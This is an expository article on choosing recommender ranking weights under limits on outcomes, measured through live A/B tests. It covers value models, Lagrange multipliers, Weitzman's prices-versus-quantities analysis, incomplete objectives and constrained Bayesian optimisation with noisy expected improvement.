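# Tuning a recommender's ranking weights under constraints, when outcomes can be measured only by field experiments

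## Ranking weights, live tests and the statement of the problem

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. Such systems run the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X and the product lists of online shops. Someone who opens a feed could see any of several thousand posts but will look at only a few dozen, so the order largely determines what they see. Many large platforms compute the order with a formula that multiplies each of several predictions about a post by a weight and adds up the results. Machine-learning models supply the predictions but not the weights, which have to be chosen separately. A team usually wants to raise one measured result, such as conversations between friends, without letting others, such as time spent or the reach of small creators, fall too far. It can't calculate in advance how new weights will affect these results,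 so it has to test them on real users and measure what happens.

### From predictions to an order

Steps that need less computation cut down the pool of posts before the main ranking begins. On Instagram, a lightweight model selects about 700 posts and the system then scores about 500 of them, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. For each post, a larger model predicts what the user would do, such as like it, comment on it, share it, hide it or look at it for more than ten seconds. Some predictions are about opinions rather than behaviour. Meta surveys Facebook users on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts people will find worthwhile.

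Sorting needs a single number per post, so the system has to merge the predictions. The *value model* is the formula that does this. An engineering post by Meta (2023) on Instagram's Explore page gives the general shape:

Expected value = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) − w₃ × P(see less) + …

Each P is a predicted probability for one user and one post, and each w is a weight that applies to everybody. In practice, the value model also contains rules. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (Letham and Bakshy, 2019) describes Facebook's value model as a collection of weights and rules, where some rules apply extra weights under certain conditions. Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card* lists boosts for close friends and holidays, demotions for posts that are inappropriate but don't clearly break the platform's standards, and a reordering step that mixes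 media types.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect a ranking. Suppose a recommender is ranking three posts for one user's feed. The weights on likes and hides stay at 1 and −10, while the weight on comments rises from 2 to 10.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(hide) | Score with comment weight 2 | Score with comment weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.24 (first) | 0.48 (second) |
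| A neighbour's complaint about parking | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.11 (third) | 0.75 (first) |
| A stranger's recipe video | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.22 (second) | 0.30 (third) |

Both columns of scores use the same predictions, but the complaint moves from the bottom to the top. It passes the recipe when the comment weight reaches about 3.6 and passes the photo at 4.6. Raising the weight further doesn't change the order for this user. Doubling all the weights wouldn't change it either, since the order in a plain weighted sum depends only on the ratios between the weights.

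For one person, then, the order changes in jumps. These jumps come at different settings for different people, so the average over millions of people changes gradually. *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) reports from work at Meta that a small change in such a parameter generally produces a small change in average results. Experimenters can therefore guess how an untested setting will do from the results of nearby settings.

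Ranking weights can differ widely between actions. When X, then still called Twitter, published its ranking code in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply weight fell to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that the viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the 2026 code, makes this point about the weight of −234 on reporting a post. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score. If a viewer has a one in ten thousand chance of reporting a post, that term lowers the post's score by about 0.023, roughly as much as a 5% chance of a like raises it.

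Shopping platforms also use weighted scores, but with different terms. *OneRank* (2026) describes a score for the shopping platform Shopee with one term each for expected sales, advertising revenue and relevance to the search. The company tunes each term's coefficient "to balance user experience and business objectives".

### What a live test measures

A *policy* is one complete setting of the weights and other parameters being tuned, so the two columns of scores in the table come from two policies. The policy now in use is the *baseline*. Meta says Explore has "literally hundreds" of tunable parameters. Letham and Bakshy varied 10 to 20 parameters at a time on Facebook's News Feed.

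The second policy in the table may not bring more comments, even though it puts the post with the highest predicted chance of a comment first. A user who sees a parking complaint at the top of the feed might close the app, or might comment, get an answer and come back in the evening to reply. Predictions about single posts don't account for these responses. Letham and Bakshy tried replaying past sessions under new policies and adding up the predicted comments and clicks. The totals correlated with the results of live tests but were generally too large, and the error grew as a policy moved away from the baseline. Letham and Bakshy suspect that the replay missed how people ration their time and attention. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose *Baseline and Incremental* describes current practice on Instagram's feed, also test on live traffic because replay cannot measure how users respond.

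The live test is an *A/B test*. The platform randomly assigns users to groups, called arms, and gives each arm a different policy, with one arm staying on the baseline. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, so a later difference between them reflects the policies and chance. The platform compares the arms on *outcomes*, such as comments per user, days active, posts created and time spent. It measures many outcomes for every arm in a single test and usually reports them as percentage changes from the baseline.

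Feng and colleagues say that many of these tests take weeks to give meaningful results, because the effect of a change shifts over time and the most active users tend to enter a test first. In one Meta test, the arm that looked best on the first day was no longer the best a week later. A team that must wait weeks for each result gets through two to four rounds of testing.

Live tests are also noisy, even at Instagram's scale. Chen and colleagues gave each arm 3% of traffic and measured for seven days. The margin of error on sessions, meaning separate visits to the app, was about ±0.020%, and the differences they were trying to detect were at most about 0.05%. Meta has so many users that it considers even a small relative gain in sessions worthwhile. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of users, so halving it would take four times as many users, or 12% of traffic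 per arm.

The number of users then limits how many policies can be tested. If arms share no users, a platform can fit at most 33 arms with 3% of users each, or eight with 12% each. Feng and colleagues say a round usually has 8 to 64 arms. Four rounds of 64 arms would test 256 policies, far fewer than the 59,049 needed to try every combination of just three values for each of ten weights.

Another difficulty with measuring many outcomes is that some will seem to change by chance. The six experiments of Chen and colleagues produced 270 comparisons, about fourteen of which would have looked significant at the usual 95% level by chance alone. To deal with this, they chose in advance which outcomes would decide each case. A team that has promised to protect a long list of outcomes has less freedom to make that choice.

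### Objective, constraints and the formal problem

Improving one outcome often worsens another. One of the Instagram changes added a term for the chance that a user taps "See more" to ask for more posts like a recommended one. At launch, it raised the measure of interest in recommended posts by 0.63% and lowered time spent on the feed by 0.118%. Whether that was a good trade depends on how large a drop in time spent the team would accept, which cannot be determined from the data. The change would have failed if the team had set a limit of 0.1% beforehand, but passed with a limit of 0.2%.

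The usual way to make such a decision explicit is to pick one outcome as the *objective*, to be made as large as possible, and to turn others into *constraints*, each with a *limit* that it may not pass. Letham and Bakshy write the problem as

maximise f(x) over x, subject to c_j(x) ≥ 0 for every j = 1, …, J.

Here x is the policy, a list of parameter values, each of which may vary only within a range the team has chosen. The true value of the objective under policy x is f(x), and each c_j(x) is the margin by which one constrained outcome stays within its limit. Suppose time spent may fall by at most 1%, and let g(x) be its percentage change from the baseline. Then c(x) = g(x) + 1, which is zero when the fall is exactly 1% and negative when it is larger. For an outcome that should not rise, such as reports of abuse, the sign of g(x) flips, so a maximum increase of 2% gives c(x) = 2 − g(x).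 A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint.

Their example is the Facebook News Feed. A team might tune the value model to maximise a measure of meaningful interactions, the aim that Facebook announced for the feed in 2018, subject to constraints on other engagement outcomes and on "ecosystem-related" ones. An ecosystem outcome concerns creators, other users or the platform as a whole, as well as the person whose feed has changed. In one News Feed run with 13 parameters and three constraints, most of the first 20 policies that Letham and Bakshy tried violated at least one constraint, by the best estimate. None of the others beat the baseline, which staff had tuned by hand.

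The team cannot observe f or c_j directly. A test of policy x returns y = f(x) + ε, where ε is a roughly normal random error whose typical size the team can estimate from the same test. Measurements of the constrained outcomes also have errors. If the limit is again a 1% fall, and a test shows a fall of 0.9% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, the policy looks feasible, but without other information there is still about a 31% chance that the true fall exceeds 1%. If three constraints are all this close and their errors are independent, the chance that the policy satisfies all three is only about one in three. The best policies tend to be close to the limits because the objective and the constrained outcomes trade off against each other.

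### Why this is not ordinary model training

Tuning weights uses tools from machine learning, but it differs from training the models that make the predictions. Each time the platform shows a post, it records whether the user commented. To train a model that predicts comments, engineers adjust it until its predictions fit these records. Meta can retrain Explore's models every hour as new records arrive.

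No record contains the correct value of a weight. A more accurate comment model better estimates how likely a comment is, but it doesn't help determine how much a comment should count relative to a like. Outcomes such as days active are measured for a whole policy applied to a whole population, so weeks of testing on what may be millions of people produce one uncertain number per outcome for each policy. Engineers can't compute from that number which way to move each weight, whereas they can when training a neural network. Changing the weights is faster than measuring the effect. Chen and colleagues describe the value model as "a formula, not a learned function", in which a new term is a configuration change that engineers can ship or undo within hours.

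The mathematics also takes the limits as given, so someone has to set them. On Explore, the team specifies the goal and the thresholds for other metrics before an automated search begins. Who sets those thresholds, and on what grounds, can matter as much as how well the search runs, because a different limit can make a different policy the best one. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, by Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, lists creators, users, advertisers, regulators and the company itself among those with an interest in the ranking. Regulators can impose duties, but the company's staff choose the constraints.

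Once the limits are set, it is still hard to search a space of ten or twenty parameters with a few dozen tests. Experts long did this by hand. Feng and colleagues report better results with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the policies tested so far and uses it to pick the next ones. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) presents a system of the same name that uses AI agents to propose weights and still evaluates them with live A/B tests.

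The search for better weights relies on measurements that can mislead in several ways. The number of sessions in a week may be a poor predictor of whether people still use the app a year later. A change to one person's feed also affects the friends whose posts they now comment on, and those friends may be in another arm of the test. Gains can also fade. The team launched one of the Instagram terms after measuring, and replicating, a 0.066% rise in sessions. When Chen and colleagues measured its contribution again, after eight weeks of changes to the surrounding weights, they got 0.009%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. They attributed the drop to the retuning. Part of it may have been due to luck in the first measurements, since teams launch the changes that happen to test well.

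## What theory says about limits, weights and trade-offs

A team that could measure every outcome without error would still have to decide how much of one outcome to give up for another. Economists and mathematicians developed most of the theory of such choices for other purposes, such as pollution control.

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every outcome and better on at least one. Suppose policies A and B both raise comments by 3%, but A lowers time spent by 1% and B lowers it by 3%. A dominates B, so a team that cares only about these two outcomes has no reason to choose B. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. A team whose policy is already on the frontier can improve one outcome only by making another worse.

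The two usual ways to pick a point on the frontier are to choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of outcomes, or to maximise one outcome under limits on the rest, as Letham and Bakshy do. The outcome weights in the sum apply to measured results, such as the change in time spent, whereas ranking weights apply to predictions about a single post.

Planners used limits in this way long before recommender feeds existed. Schwarz, Bowen and colleagues (1981), in *Guidance for Decision*, give the example of an official with $200 million to spend on a dam, who takes the designs that fit the budget and ranks them by power output. They think the method works well when one benefit dominates and the main costs are in money. This is rarely true of a feed. They also discuss turning every goal into a constraint and accepting any option that meets them all, with the risk that none does. A team avoids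 that risk if it sets its limits by how far each outcome may fall from the baseline, because the baseline always satisfies them.

### The exchange rate behind a limit

Suppose a team tunes one parameter, x, from a baseline of 0. The team wants to increase comments, which change by 4x − x² percent. Time spent changes by −x percent, and the team allows it to fall by at most 1 percent.

Comments rise until x = 2, where the gain is 4%, and then fall. Policies beyond x = 2 are dominated, so the frontier runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The limit caps x at 1. Comments are still rising at that point, so the team chooses x = 1 and gains 3%. The limit *binds*, meaning it rules out a policy the team would otherwise prefer.

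At x = 1, comments are rising at a rate of 4 − 2x = 2 points per unit of x and time spent is falling by one point per unit, so the exchange rate is 2 points of comments per point of time spent. Loosening the limit on time spent from −1 to −1.1 would raise the gain in comments from 3% to 3.19%, close to the 0.2-point increase expected at this rate. Anyone who sets a binding limit also sets an exchange rate, perhaps without knowing its value.

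The general method is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. Here c(x) = 1 − x is the margin by which time spent stays within its limit, and the sum is

4x − x² + λ(1 − x).

Its slope is 4 − 2x − λ, which is zero at x = 1 when λ = 2. The multiplier λ is the exchange rate, and each constraint has its own. A constraint that doesn't bind has a multiplier of zero. With a limit of −3, for example, the team would stop at x = 2 anyway, so loosening the limit would gain it nothing.

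A weighted sum can lead to the same policy. If a point of time spent counts twice as much as a point of comments, the total is 4x − x² − 2x, which is highest at x = 1. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on training neural networks under constraints, proves that this works for convex problems, which in this setting means that the frontier never bends inward. But the team has to know the right weight, which is the slope of the frontier at the policy it is looking for.

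Guessing the weight can take many training runs. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none produced an average of 70%. The closest one that satisfied the constraint gave 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusted the weight during training reached 84%. A finer grid might have found a good fixed weight, but it would have required more training runs. This is less of a problem in live tuning, because a test measures each outcome separately. A team can recalculate the weighted sum for any weight without running the test again, although it may then want to test other policies.

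The slope of the frontier shows which trades are possible, but not which are worth making. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much a decision maker must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. If the team in the example wants at least 3 points of comments for each point of time spent that it loses, a limit of −1 is too loose, and the team should stop at x = 0.5, where the exchange rate is 3.

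### Frontiers that bend inward

Some points on a frontier are out of reach of any weighted sum. Consider three policies.

| Policy | Change in comments | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% |
| B | +1% | −1% |
| C | +4% | −2% |

None of the three options dominates another, so all are on the frontier. If w is the weight on time spent, the totals are 0 for A, 1 − w for B and 4 − 2w for C. B beats A only if w is below 1, and it beats C only if w is above 3, so no weight selects B. A limit that keeps time spent from falling below −1 does select it.

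The frontier bends inward at B because giving up the first point of time spent gains one point of comments, while giving up the next gains three. Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth example in which a weighted sum can reach only the two ends of the frontier. One end breaks the limit and the other gives up far more of the objective than necessary. Setting limits can reach every point on any frontier. Even without an inward bend, weights are hard to use where the frontier is almost straight, because a slight error in the weight greatly changes the chosen policy.

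The gap may matter less to a platform than to someone training a single neural network. A platform could give policy A to half its users and policy C to the other half. Comments would rise by 2% on average and time spent would fall by 1%, a better result than B's. This works only if the two groups don't affect each other and the platform is willing to keep both policies running.

### When the frontier moves

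A limit and a weight that give the same setting today can give different settings after the next change to the system. Suppose a new ranking model makes time spent fall by 1.5x instead of x, while comments still change by 4x − x². Keeping the limit of 1 on the fall in time spent gives x = 0.67, and keeping the weight of 2 gives x = 0.5. If time spent still falls by x but comments now change by 5x − x², the limit gives x = 1 and the weight gives x = 1.5.

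| Situation | What the team keeps | x | Change in comments | Change in time spent | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Limit or weight | 1 | +3% | −1% | 2 |
| Time spent falls by 1.5x | Limit of −1 | 0.67 | +2.2% | −1% | 1.78 |
| Time spent falls by 1.5x | Weight of 2 | 0.5 | +1.75% | −0.75% | 2 |
| Comments change by 5x − x² | Limit of −1 | 1 | +4% | −1% | 3 |
| Comments change by 5x − x² | Weight of 2 | 1.5 | +5.25% | −1.5% | 2 |

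A binding limit fixes the loss and lets the exchange rate vary, while a weight does the opposite. Whether to keep the limit or the weight depends on why the team chose 1%. If a larger fall would cause serious harm or break a promise, and smaller falls do little damage, the team should keep the limit. In the 1.5x case, stopping at x = 0.5 would give up 0.47 points of comments to avoid a fall in time spent that the limit allows. In the last case, keeping the weight would make time spent fall half a point more than the limit allows.

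If the team chose 1% because it was willing to trade a point of time spent for two points of comments, it should keep the weight. In the 1.5x case, going from x = 0.5 to x = 0.67 would reduce time spent by another 0.25 points and add only 0.47 points of comments, less than the 0.50 the team would want in return.

Many limits are probably somewhere in between, with harm that grows as the loss grows. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), analysed this case for a regulator who can either set a price for something, such as clean air, or order a fixed amount of it, without knowing exactly what it will cost to produce. In a feed, the thing to produce is protection of time spent, and its cost is the comments forgone. An outcome weight is a price and a limit is a quantity. The advantage of the price is approximately

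Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

C″ is how quickly the cost of one more unit rises as the amount grows, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. B″ is how quickly the benefit of one more unit changes as the amount grows, and it is normally negative because that benefit shrinks. Setting a price is better than setting a quantity when C″ is larger than the size of B″, and worse when C″ is smaller. Errors about the benefit hurt both rules equally if they are independent of errors about the cost, so they don't appear in the formula.

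In the example, C″ is 2, since the exchange rate along the frontier changes by 2 for each point of time spent. If each lost point does the same harm as the one before, B″ is zero and the weight is better. If the harm of a further point rises by more than 2 with every point lost, the limit is better. If it rises by 6, the best response to the faster growth in comments would be to let time spent fall by 1.125%, which is much closer to the limit's 1% than to the weight's 1.5%. Weitzman mentions that the benefit may change very quickly around the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming.

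The formula assumes that the error shifts the marginal cost by the same amount everywhere. That fits the change in comments in the table but not the 1.5x case, where the slope changes too. Weitzman shows that uncertainty about the slope favours quantities. In *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, Hill (2024) compares carbon taxes with emission permits and finds that the best permits are strictly more efficient than the best tax when uncertainty about the slope is too severe to justify any single probability distribution. This is a reason to use limits when teams can't predict how the next ranking model will alter the trade-off, although Hill's result relies on a cautious decision rule that judges each option by its worst plausible case.

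The choice between a weight and a limit matters only while the rule stays fixed. Weitzman points out that if a regulator could revise the price or the quantity continually and producers responded at once, it would make no difference which one it used. Retuning a feed by live test takes weeks, though automatically adjusting the weights after launch can shorten the wait.

### The sharp edge of a limit

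A common objection to hard limits is that a loss just inside the limit has no effect on the choice, while a loss just outside it rules a policy out. Suppose time spent may fall by at most 1%. A policy that raises comments by 3.00% and lowers time spent by 0.99% is then chosen over one that raises comments by 2.99% and lowers time spent by 0.10%. A policy that raises comments by 5% and lowers time spent by 1.01% is rejected. Few managers who compared these numbers would make either choice.

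Ramirez and colleagues partly accept the objection. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for preferences without a clear threshold. By that test, many limits on engagement outcomes look doubtful as constraints, because a company that accepts a 0.9% fall in time spent would probably accept a 1.1% fall for a large enough gain.

Some proponents of limits defend them mainly on grounds of accountability. A limit is a number in the outcome's own units, so other people can check whether a policy meets it and can see when someone loosens it. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much, but people can mistake it for routine tuning.

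A team can also find the worst cases by looking at the exchange rate. In the comparison above, the winning policy reduces time spent by an extra 0.89 points in exchange for 0.01 points of comments. A team that sees this can tighten the limit and choose again, which is one reason to show managers the frontier.

A limit can have a softer edge, too. Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation* (1978), argues that neither a pure price nor a pure quota is likely to be the best rule. Under his assumptions, which include roughly linear marginal costs and benefits, the best rule pays a price for output and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. For the feed, with a fall in time spent of z percent, the team would maximise

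gain in comments − 2z − (q/2)(z − 1)².

With q = 0 this is the weighted sum, and with a very large q it holds the fall at the 1% target. For values in between, each extra point of lost time counts for more than the previous one. If q is 2 and comments change by 5x − x², the best fall is 1.25%, halfway between the 1% given by the limit and the 1.5% given by the weight. When the uncertainties are independent, the best q equals the rate at which the marginal benefit declines. The team then has to estimate that rate, which it may know little about, as well as a target and a weight.

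Measurement error makes it hard to tell whether a policy near a limit meets it, so the team has to decide how sure it wants to be that a policy meets all the limits.

### Which ranking weights to try

Limits and outcome weights help a team choose between policies. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, study which ranking weights are good in the first place. Their model has one user and two producers with one item each. The platform ranks the items with a value model that covers several behaviours. On reflection, the user would value one item more than the other, and the user does best when that item is ranked first.

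Behaviours differ in three ways in this model. *Value-faithfulness* is how much higher the expected prediction is for the better item than for the worse one. *Noise* is the variance of the error in the prediction, which tends to be larger for behaviours with little training data. *Strategy-robustness* is how much it costs a producer to inflate the behaviour, for example by writing a clickbait title to attract clicks. The best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by noise:

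wⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / σⱼ².

Suppose the predicted chance of a favourable survey answer is 0.3 higher for the better item and has a variance of 0.09. The predicted chance of a click is only 0.1 higher, but its variance is 0.01. Dividing each difference by the variance of the prediction gives 3.3 and 10, so the click should get three times the weight of the survey answer, even though the survey answer is better evidence of value. These weights put the better item first about 84% of the time, compared with about 78% for weights proportional to value-faithfulness alone.

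Gaming doesn't change the best weights for the user. In equilibrium both producers put the same effort into inflating each behaviour, and the effects cancel out. That effort still leaves producers worse off, so they do better when the weights favour behaviours that are hard to inflate. Noise in the predictions can help or hurt them. When predictions are very noisy, effort is pointless because luck decides the order, and when predictions are very accurate, a little effort can't close the gap. The best weights for users and for producers can therefore differ widely, which gives the platform another trade-off.

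The cancellation assumes that both producers face the same costs and that their effort doesn't change what the items are worth. Milli and colleagues note that the result would fail if effort made items better. It would presumably also fail if chasing clicks made items worse, which is what platforms usually worry about.

They tested the formula for users on links from a dataset of about 70 million shared on Facebook. For each month in 2017, they took the links with at least 100,000 views and ranked them by six reactions, such as "like", "love" and "angry", using weights estimated from the previous month. Their weights produced more user value than weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction five times as much as a like. The top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites.

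The test is weaker than a live experiment. Milli and colleagues treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and scored the other reactions by their correlation with it, so a different standard might have led to different weights. They also reranked past links without showing the new order to anyone. They suggest using the theory to narrow the set of weights to test on live users.

### What an incomplete objective leaves out

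A team can only set limits on outcomes it has thought of and can measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when the objective omits something people value. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people prefer more of each. The attributes share limited resources, so raising some indefinitely means lowering others. An optimiser maximises an objective that covers only some of the attributes.

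Their main theorem assumes that, for any level of true utility, the possible states that reach that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising an incomplete objective will bring true utility below any given level, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every optimisation method and for every incomplete objective that rises with each attribute it covers. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it the result fails for some incomplete objectives.

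The paper's example is a recommender that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. An optimiser that counts only revenue and engagement quality raises those two and lets the others fall. True utility climbs to 20 when all four are at 5, then drops to about 14 as diversity and well-being reach zero. It stops falling there because pushing diversity and well-being below zero would free no more resources. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an attribute that keeps freeing resources however far it falls.

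Constraints prevent this outcome only if they cover every attribute that matters. With lower limits of 5 on both diversity and well-being, the optimiser stops at the best total, 20. With a limit on diversity alone, it drives well-being to zero and the total ends at about 17. The theorem still applies when all attributes but one have limits, because its proof fixes a lower bound for the others and lets that one fall. If every attribute has a lower limit, true utility can't fall below the value it has when all of them are at their limits.

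In practice, the missing limit is likely to be on whatever is hardest to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe ad revenue as easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity as costly to measure, and community well-being as extremely difficult to measure. They prove that a suitably chosen objective is safe if the optimiser leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, but concede that this is hard to require when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

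Another of their results is more encouraging for live tuning. If the objective includes the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most utility, and the optimiser doesn't waste resources, then small enough increases in the objective also increase true utility. A tuning run with narrow parameter ranges and limits of about 1% makes small moves, so the theorem about unlimited optimisation is a poor guide to what one such run will do.

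Small moves can add up, however. Suppose each launch in a series lowers the example recommender's diversity and well-being by the full 1% that the limits allow, measured from the latest baseline. The first launch raises the total from 16 to about 16.7. After about 34 launches, diversity and well-being are down to 5 and the total peaks at 20. Every later launch would still satisfy its limits but lower the total. Measuring the limits from the starting point would prevent that decline, but 1% limits would then also have stopped the total at about 16.7.

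## The search algorithm and its tests on known functions

After setting its objective and limits, a team still has to find a good policy with few live tests. *Efficient tuning of online systems using Bayesian optimization* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual manual method as trying a few values of one parameter at a time. This can miss settings that work well only in combination. *Bayesian optimisation* instead varies all the parameters together and uses a model of the results so far to help choose the next policies to test.

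### How the search proceeds

The first batch has to cover the allowed range of every parameter, because nobody yet knows where the good policies are. Random points tend to clump and leave gaps, so teams often use a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills the space more evenly. After testing this batch, the team goes through three steps in each round:

1. Fit a *Gaussian process* to each outcome, using every result so far. This model predicts the outcome of an untested policy and gives a standard deviation for the prediction.
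2. Score untested policies by how much they are likely to improve on the best feasible policy so far.
3. Test a batch of policies with high scores and add the results to the data.

The team stops when it runs out of time or when further gains look too small to matter. At Facebook, Letham and colleagues routinely tuned up to 20 parameters together and often tested up to 50 policies in one batch. Frazier (2018) also writes in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* that most successful applications tune no more than about 20 parameters.

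### Predicting an untested policy

A Gaussian process rests on the assumption that similar policies have similar results. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), expresses this as the covariance between the outcomes of policies x and x′ before anyone has tested either. One common choice is

k(x, x′) = α₀ exp(−Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

Here α₀ is the variance of the outcome before any tests, and αᵢ controls how quickly the outcome can change with parameter i. If αᵢ is close to zero, that parameter has little effect on the outcome. The software estimates these numbers from the test results, for example by choosing the values that make the results most probable.

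Let X be the list of tested policies and y their measured results, as changes from the baseline. If the model expects no change before it has any data, its prediction for policy x has mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x, X) [K + T]⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + T]⁻¹ k(X, x).

K holds the covariances between the tested policies, and the diagonal of T holds the error variance of each test. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured results, in which nearby policies and precise tests tend to get more weight. The variance shrinks from its prior value as tests accumulate nearby.

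With a single test, the matrices reduce to ordinary numbers. Suppose the gain in comments has a standard deviation of 0.5 points before any tests, and a test with a standard error of 0.25 measures a gain of 0.6. The model then makes these predictions:

| Policy | Correlation with the tested policy | Predicted gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested policy | 1 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| A close neighbour | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
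| A distant policy | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A team can learn a lot about the neighbour from the test, but almost nothing about the distant policy. The predicted gain for the tested policy itself is 0.48, below the measured 0.6, because part of a large measured gain is probably luck. This correction matters when a team picks the best of fifty noisy results.

The model can be inaccurate if the kernel describes the outcome poorly. For example, a rule in the value model that switches on at some threshold could make an outcome jump, and a smooth kernel would blur the jump. With few tests, the estimates of the αᵢ are also rough, so the standard deviations may be too small or too large.

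### Scoring the candidates

The most common score is *expected improvement*. Frazier traces the search method that uses it to work by Močkus in 1975, which a 1998 paper by Jones and colleagues made popular. Let f* be the objective value of the best feasible policy so far. A new policy with value f(x) improves on it by f(x) − f* if that is positive, and by nothing otherwise, since the team can still launch the old one. Averaging this gain over the model's prediction gives

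EI(x) = (μ(x) − f*) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − f*) / σ(x).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The score rises with both the predicted gain and the uncertainty.

A policy that breaks a limit brings no improvement, however good its objective. If the model's errors about the objective and the constraints are independent, the score for a constrained problem is the product

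EI(x) × P(c₁(x) ≥ 0) × … × P(c_J(x) ≥ 0).

Each c_j(x) is the margin by which an outcome stays within its limit. If the model predicts a margin of μ_j(x) with standard deviation σ_j(x), the probability that the outcome stays within its limit is Φ(μ_j(x)/σ_j(x)).

Suppose the best feasible gain in comments so far is 0, and time spent must not fall by more than 1%. The team can test one of two candidates next.

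| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted gain in comments (standard deviation) | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.35 (0.40) |
| Expected improvement | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Predicted fall in time spent (standard deviation) | 0.9% (0.2) | 0.6% (0.2) |
| Chance of feasibility | 69% | 98% |
| Score | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The team tests B first, even though A has the larger predicted gain. A would come first if its chance of feasibility were above about 74%. A policy can also rank first because its gain is uncertain. A third candidate with a predicted gain of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a 98% chance of feasibility would score 0.39, slightly more than B. Testing it might reveal a large gain, and if the result is bad, the team loses only the test.

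The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for a feed. If a policy raises comments more than the model predicted, it may well also lower time spent more than predicted. In the extreme case where the two errors always go together, A would score only 0.23 and B 0.36. The product is therefore too high for policies near a limit when improving the objective tends to worsen the constrained outcome.

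High-scoring policies tend to be close neighbours, so a batch of the ten highest scorers might contain ten almost identical policies. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that fills a batch one policy at a time. After choosing the first policy, the method draws possible results for it from the model, scores the remaining policies under each possible result and averages the scores. A near copy of the first policy then scores low, because testing it would add little to what could be learned from testing the first.

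Expected improvement measures only the immediate gain from a test, so a policy that is surely infeasible scores zero, even if testing it would show where a limit lies and so help the next round. Another score, the knowledge gradient, includes what a test would reveal about all policies. Frazier says it can do substantially better when noise is high, but Letham and colleagues note that it has no simple version for noisy constraints.

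### When nobody knows which policy is best

The formulas above use f*, the true value of the best feasible policy tested so far. A live test measures every value with error, so the team doesn't know which tested policy is best, what its true value is, or whether it is feasible.

A common shortcut is to treat the model's best estimate as the truth. For the constraints, software may accept a tested policy as feasible only if its modelled probability of being feasible is high enough, such as 95%. Such cut-offs can distort the search. Suppose an earlier policy has a gain of 0.4 and an even chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, candidate B has an expected improvement of 0.14 over it. If it isn't, the best feasible gain is still 0 and B's expected improvement is 0.39. The average over the two cases is 0.26, but a 95% cut-off excludes the earlier policy and so always gives 0.39.

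Letham and colleagues take this average over everything that is uncertain about the tested policies. From the Gaussian processes, they draw one possible set of true values for the objective and constraints of every tested policy. Within that draw there is no noise, so it is clear which policies are feasible and which of them is best. They refit the models as if these values were exact, compute the constrained score of each candidate, and repeat with other draws. The final score, which they call *noisy expected improvement*, is the average:

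NEI(x) ≈ (1/N) Σₖ EI_c(x | f̃ₖ, c̃ₖ).

Here f̃ₖ and c̃ₖ are the true values in draw k, and EI_c is the constrained score. For a batch, the draws also cover the policies already chosen but not yet tested. If no tested policy is feasible in some draw, a new policy scores (μ(x) + M) times its chance of feasibility, where M is large enough to make any feasible policy better than none. This case should rarely arise in live tuning, because the baseline satisfies limits set relative to itself.

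Averaging over draws requires more computation than the simple formula. To save time, the paper uses a Sobol sequence, which spreads the draws evenly. On one test problem, 16 of these draws found the highest-scoring policy as accurately as 50 ordinary random ones.

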